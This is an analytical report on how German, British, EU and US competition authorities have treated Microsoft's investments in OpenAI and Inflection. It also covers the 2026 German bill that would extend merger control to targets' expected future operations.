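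Hoffman's dual role also matters to the German case, because personal links are among the "plus factors" for material competitive influence. Microsoft had not appointed Hoffman to OpenAI's board, but he held both roles during the years when, according to the Bundeskartellamt, Microsoft gained its influence. The link ended soon after the 2023 investment.

The report also cites a November 2023 interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft could continue the work alone if OpenAI disappeared, and that it had the necessary people, computing power, data and rights. If he was right, OpenAI depended on Microsoft more than the reverse, at least in the short term.

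Some of the most striking findings do not name the companies involved. For example, at least one cloud provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to use them to train its own models. The provider could be Microsoft, Amazon or Google, so this is not evidence about the OpenAI partnership in particular.

FTC staff identified three possible risks to competition: the partnerships could limit other developers' access to computing power and skilled engineers, make it harder for AI developers to change cloud provider, and give cloud providers sensitive information that their rivals lack. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's announcement that the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key resources.

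All five commissioners voted to let the staff publish the report, but two objected to the part about risks. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even the partnerships themselves. He called that part speculation and advised readers to skip it or treat it with great scepticism. His objection is fair with respect to the evidence, since the staff wrote that measuring the effects on competition was beyond the scope of their report, but it does not affect their description of the contracts.

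### The wider US investigation of Microsoft

The FTC also has an investigation that could lead to enforcement. It opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft in 2024 after more than a year of informal interviews with competitors and business partners, according to Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024). Most of its questions to Microsoft were about software licensing, particularly whether Microsoft makes its products harder or more expensive to use on rival clouds.

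About a third of the questions concerned AI. Fortune (2025) reported that they reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after deciding to invest in OpenAI. If so, the partnership may have removed a potential competitor to OpenAI. The CMA, by contrast, was mainly concerned about rivals losing access to OpenAI's models. Holmes reported in *Microsoft’s AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe* that FTC officials also asked Microsoft's rivals about Microsoft's exclusive right to run OpenAI's models on its cloud and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

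The investigation continued after the administration changed in 2025, and Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, took charge of it. In early 2026 the agency sent formal demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. It had made no final decision by mid-February, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). Woollacott (2026) reported in *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* that in late October US technology managers were still calling on regulators to act against Microsoft's licensing practices.

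### How the legal tests compare

The German and British authorities both dated Microsoft's influence over OpenAI to about 2019, and neither could review the partnership. In Germany, OpenAI had been too small at the time. In the UK, the deadline for acting on the 2019 investment had passed, and Microsoft's influence had not since risen to the next level of control.

The CMA needed evidence that Microsoft could determine OpenAI's policy. To reopen its case, the Bundeskartellamt would have needed only a new transaction that substantially strengthened Microsoft's existing link to OpenAI, because OpenAI was by then active enough in Germany for merger control to apply. Microsoft gained an observer seat a few weeks after the German finding, which might have raised the question of whether the link had become substantially stronger, although an observer without a vote adds little to an investor's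 power.

| Authority | Question | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundeskartellamt | Did Microsoft gain or substantially strengthen material competitive influence while OpenAI had substantial operations in Germany? | No duty to notify; influence dates from 2019, or 2021 at the latest | 15 November 2023 |
| European Commission (merger control) | Did Microsoft gain lasting control? | No | Reported in April 2024, announced on 28 June 2024 |
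| European Commission (antitrust) | Could exclusivity clauses harm competitors? | Still gathering information | As of June 2024 |
| FTC (study) | How do the partnerships work? | Staff report with no legal assessment | 17 January 2025 |
| CMA | Did Microsoft move from material influence to de facto control? | No; material influence dates from 2019 | 5 March 2025 |
| FTC (investigation of Microsoft) | Has Microsoft illegally monopolised business software and cloud markets? | No final decision | As of February 2026 |

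## What happened after the finding

Andreas Mundt had said that the Bundeskartellamt would reconsider the duty to notify if Microsoft's influence grew. Microsoft has since lost much of its exclusive role as OpenAI's cloud provider. But in October 2025 it received a conventional shareholding of more than 25%, the level at which German merger control can apply without any proof of influence.

No German notification or renewed review of the partnership has become public. There may still have been one, since the authority did not disclose its first examination until it had finished.

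### The October 2025 restructuring

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This type of US company has ordinary shares, and its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The change removed the cap on investors' returns. In a joint statement that day, Microsoft and OpenAI put Microsoft's holding at about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% and kept the right to appoint the company's board.

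German law treats a 25% holding as a concentration in its own right because a shareholder of that size can usually influence the company. In a German stock corporation, for example, a shareholder with more than a quarter of the votes can generally block changes to the articles of association.

Microsoft may not have first reached that level in October 2025. The companies calculated the 27% as if all convertible securities had been converted into shares, so Microsoft's actual share of the capital or votes could differ. They also said that Microsoft had previously held 32.5% on a similar basis, excluding the effect of recent funding rounds.

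If Microsoft's earlier capped right to profits already counted as a share of OpenAI's capital, Microsoft had passed 25% before the restructuring and its holding then shrank, which is not an acquisition. If the capped right did not count, Microsoft first reached 25% in October 2025, and the rule on shares applied. The Bundeskartellamt did not say in 2023 which view it took.

Even on the second view, Section 37(2) GWB would exempt the restructuring unless it substantially strengthened the existing link between the two companies. Microsoft exchanged a limited claim on profits for a share in the company with no limit on returns. That is a real change in its financial position, but it did not gain control of the board.

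Under the new contract terms, Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal it had obtained in January 2025 on new computing capacity, so OpenAI became freer to buy elsewhere. But OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now run until 2032. A commitment of that size ties OpenAI to Microsoft for years, though it also makes Microsoft more dependent on a single customer.

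The strongest argument for a duty to notify is therefore based on the new shareholding rather than the contracts. The argument is reasonable, but Microsoft has a good answer to it because the exclusivity was loosened. The question could arise again if later share sales to new investors diluted Microsoft's stake to below 25% and Microsoft then bought enough shares to go back above that level, since it would reach the threshold again.

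OpenAI's size in Germany is unlikely to be an obstacle to merger control any longer. The company does not report German turnover separately, but at 20 euros a month before tax, about 73,000 subscribers would take it past the ordinary threshold of 17.5 million euros. For a deal in October 2025, the relevant year would be 2024, the second full year after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI very probably passed the threshold that year even without counting sales to businesses.

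The turnover test also removes the need to value the deal, which is harder for an exchange of old rights for new shares than for a cash investment. If the turnover test were met, a review would depend on whether the link between Microsoft and OpenAI had become substantially stronger.

### Microsoft/Inflection and the Illumina judgment

In a 2024 deal, Microsoft hired nearly all the staff of Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, including the two co-founders. Microsoft also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's language model and entered into financing agreements, according to a second law-firm note on LexBlog.

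Microsoft argued before Britain's CMA that its deal with Inflection was not a merger. According to Noerr's *Acqui-hire* (2024), the company said that the employees had chosen to resign and sign new contracts, and that the assets it had acquired were mere "factors of production". The CMA disagreed but cleared the deal in September 2024 because few people used Inflection's products.

The European Commission also considered the deal a concentration, but Inflection's turnover was too low for EU merger control. Seven member states had asked the Commission to review it anyway under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets national authorities refer deals below the EU thresholds.

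In September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state cannot refer a deal to the Commission if it has no power to review that deal under its own law. The case concerned the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a cancer-test developer. After the ruling, the seven states withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the Inflection case.

The Bundeskartellamt then considered whether it could act itself. It examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and with Inflection's shareholders, and concluded in November 2024 that the hiring and the rights to the technology together amounted to a de facto takeover. The deal was worth more than 400 million euros, but the Bundeskartellamt decided that Pi had too few users in Germany to count as substantial operations, and ended its proceedings.

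The authority had previously been reluctant to treat hiring as a merger. In 2017 it prohibited the ticket seller Eventim from buying the artist agency Four Artists. Two years later the agency's managing director and 27 of its 45 employees moved to a new Eventim subsidiary. Noerr reports that Mundt called this "annoying" but noted that the companies did not have to notify the authority. In Inflection's case, Microsoft had also acquired rights to the technology, and this made it easier to argue that Microsoft had taken over the business and not just its staff.

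The Illumina judgment matters more for deals like Inflection than for OpenAI. Referring the OpenAI investment to the Commission would probably not have helped even under the Commission's old practice, because the Commission concluded that Microsoft had not acquired control. But when a target has few German customers, Germany can now neither review the deal itself nor refer it to the Commission.

### Microsoft's designation under Section 19a

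The Bundeskartellamt can also act against Microsoft without a merger case. On 30 September 2024 it determined that Microsoft was of "paramount significance for competition across markets", a status under Section 19a GWB it had already given Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Apple.

Parliament introduced Section 19a in 2021 to let the authority intervene earlier against large digital companies. The authority can prohibit a designated company from certain practices, such as favouring its own products or making it harder for rival products to work with them. Designation does not itself mean that the company has done anything wrong. It lasts five years, so Microsoft's runs until September 2029.

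The Bundeskartellamt's *Microsoft also subject to extended abuse control pursuant to Section 19a GWB* (2024) explains that Microsoft's position in cloud computing enables it to form partnerships with innovative AI developers, sell their models on Azure and build them into its own products. The authority gave OpenAI as its example and referred back to the 2023 finding. It thus treated the partnership as contributing to Microsoft's power, although the authority had been unable to review the partnership as a merger.

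The designation covers Microsoft as a whole. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes similar rules on large platforms, applied at the time only to Windows and LinkedIn. The Bundeskartellamt could therefore use Section 19a to examine how Microsoft builds AI into its office software, or perhaps the terms on which it offers OpenAI's models. Such a case would concern Microsoft's conduct and would not let the authority review the original investment.

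There is no public sign that the authority has used Section 19a against Microsoft's AI business. When it designated Microsoft, it had not decided whether to open proceedings on any particular practice. *Bundeskartellamt nimmt Apple und Amazon weiter ins Visier* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the authority's 2025/26 annual report gives cases against Amazon, Apple, Google, Temu and Vodafone as the main ones of recent months. Microsoft is not on that list, though such a list might leave out an early-stage inquiry.

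### The bill to count future operations

The idea of counting a target's future business in Germany predates the OpenAI case. The first draft of the 2017 reform, which created the transaction value threshold, covered companies that would only later become active in Germany, but this part was removed during the legislative process, according to Noerr's *12th amendment to the German Competition Act*. In 2022, the Monopolies Commission, an independent body that advises the government, proposed either counting likely future operations or dropping the requirement of German operations altogether.

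After the Inflection case, Mundt also called for counting future operations and lowering the minimum deal value from 400 to 300 million euros. By then, the Bundeskartellamt had received about 130 cases based on the transaction value threshold, mostly in technology and pharmaceuticals.

The economics ministry published a draft law on 4 June 2026, and the government adopted its bill in July. On 14 August it sent the bill, *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (Bundesregierung, 2026), to the Bundesrat, which represents the German states. The Bundestag was still considering the bill in mid-October, when it held a hearing with outside experts.

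The bill would combine the two routes into merger control in a new Section 35(1) GWB. All the companies involved would need a combined worldwide turnover of more than 750 million euros, and one of them more than 75 million in Germany. In addition, the deal would have to meet one of two conditions:

- another company involved has a German turnover of more than 20 million euros; or
- the consideration exceeds 400 million euros, and the target has substantial operations in Germany or is expected to have them.

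CMS's *12th Amendment to the German Act against Restraints of Competition* lists a higher transaction value threshold among the planned changes, but the bill keeps the threshold at 400 million euros. The government therefore took up only half of Mundt's proposal.

The government expects 147 fewer initial reviews and one fewer in-depth review a year because the turnover thresholds would rise. The wider transaction value threshold would have the opposite effect. Ropes & Gray's *Twelfth Draft Amendment to the German Merger Control Thresholds* (2026) warns that this threshold could apply to companies with effectively no current links to Germany.

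In its explanation of the bill, the government names Microsoft/OpenAI and Microsoft/Inflection as deals that the Bundeskartellamt could not examine because only current activity counts under the law. It argues that a digital business can disrupt German markets even if it has not yet launched there. It adds that EU merger control often does not cover such deals because the target's turnover is too low, the buyer does not gain control, or both, and that some are not reviewed anywhere in the world.

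This is a fair account of the German obstacle in 2019 and 2021, but the 2023 investment escaped review because the authority saw no stronger link between the companies. The bill does not change Section 37, which contains the requirement for a stronger link. An investor that gains influence over a very young company and puts in far more money later could still avoid review of the larger investment.

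### The 2019 and 2021 investments under the new wording

How far the bill would have closed the gap depends on how far ahead the authority may look. A merely conceivable market entry is not enough, and the government writes that a reliable forecast will usually be limited to two years. The authority could look further ahead only for clear reasons, such as long innovation cycles in an industry, and three to five years should normally be the upper limit.

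Microsoft's investment in July 2019 would easily have met the conditions on turnover and deal value. The two-year forecast would have run to July 2021. OpenAI had no commercial product when the companies signed, and it released ChatGPT more than three years later. That release falls within the upper limit of five years, but in 2019 the authority would have had to predict a product that OpenAI had not yet developed. The government itself notes that effects become harder to foresee the further a technology is from the market.

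A better clue was that Microsoft had taken on sole responsibility for commercialising the partnership's new technology, so both companies evidently expected to sell something. But it is unclear whether sales made by Microsoft would count as OpenAI's operations in Germany or as Microsoft's own. The 2019 investment would probably still not have been subject to merger control.

The March 2021 investment is a closer case. Two years later, in March 2023, ChatGPT had been available for about four months. OpenAI had also been offering other companies access to its models since 2020 and had just gained some commercial rights. The government cites digital technologies developed abroad but clearly aimed at users worldwide as a typical case for the new rule, and OpenAI's models fit that description quite well. But the authority would have had to show in 2021 that substantial German use was likely, and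 few people foresaw how popular ChatGPT would become.

The Bundeskartellamt would also have had to show that Microsoft gained or substantially strengthened its influence that year. The authority's view that the partnership deepened in 2021 supports the case for review.

| Investment | End of two-year forecast | Likely result under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | July 2021 | Probably no duty to notify, because German operations were too hard to foresee |
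| March 2021 | March 2023 | Possible duty to notify, if Microsoft gained or substantially strengthened its influence |
| January 2023 | Not needed | No change, because the authority saw no stronger link |

The new wording raises another problem for deals like Inflection. If a buyer takes a start-up's staff and the start-up's product then declines, the start-up will never have substantial operations in Germany. The test makes sense only if the authority considers what the start-up would have done without the deal. The government seems to intend this, since it lists the removal of potential German competitors among the signs of an effect in Germany, but the wording of the new Section 35 leaves it unclear.

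### The dispute about legal certainty

Companies have to decide for themselves whether a deal needs clearance. They can easily look up turnover, but they have to judge what a company's future operations will be.

Business associations objected on these grounds. BDI, the main federation of German industry, criticised the wider threshold for creating new uncertainties (*12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)*). The digital association Bitkom asked for different wording to reduce legal uncertainty, though it also wanted merger control to remain effective in digital markets (*Verfahrensvereinfachungen und -beschleunigungen im Gesetz gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen*, 2026). The insurers' association, GDV, welcomed most of the draft but called the changes to the transaction value threshold problematic (*12. Novelle des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen (GWB)*,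 2026).

They have reason to worry, because the present test was already hard to apply. Rosenfeld and Steinbarth (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*, describe two cases besides Meta/Kustomer in which the Bundeskartellamt believed the companies should have notified it and the Düsseldorf court disagreed. Both cases were about purchases by the software company Adobe. The Bundesgerichtshof has since clarified the law in Meta/Kustomer, but Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how to measure substantial operations in cases that do not involve data processing.

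The government replies that the bill would increase legal certainty. It argues that the court left open how to treat future activity, so parliament needs to settle the question. The two-year horizon and the exclusion of merely theoretical effects are meant to limit the rule's scope, and the Bundeskartellamt is to publish revised guidance by the end of July 2027. The government also says it knows of no case in which the existing threshold has prevented owners from selling a start-up.

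Its main practical concession is a short notice that companies could file instead of a full notification when a deal meets the transaction value threshold. They would describe the deal, their reasons for it, and any overlaps between their present or expected activities. The Bundeskartellamt would then have two weeks to demand a full notification, which it should do unless an in-depth review is obviously unnecessary. If it did not respond, the companies could go ahead. The government expects about 30 such notices a year, at an average fee of 1,000 euros, compared with 10,000 for an ordinary initial review.

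This would help companies that are unsure whether their target will become active in Germany, because they could file a precautionary notice at little cost. It would help less with deals that might harm competition. A&O Shearman's *German merger control amendments* points out that many companies would have to prepare a full notification in parallel in case the authority asked for one, and calls the relief "welcome but modest". The authority would be unlikely to let a large investment by Microsoft in a leading AI developer through on a two-week notice.

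The alternative would be a power to call in deals below the thresholds. Italy and Sweden have adopted this approach, but in 2024 Mundt was sceptical of it because it makes the law less predictable. Chambers reports that he has since suggested a supplementary call-in system based on clear thresholds. A call-in power would spare most companies from making forecasts, but they could not be sure in advance that the authority would not review their deal.

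The experts at the Bundestag hearing on 14 October 2026 were divided over the reform as a whole, according to *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle* (Jeglinski, 2026). A week earlier, the Greens had put forward their own motion calling for a competition law that does more for consumers.
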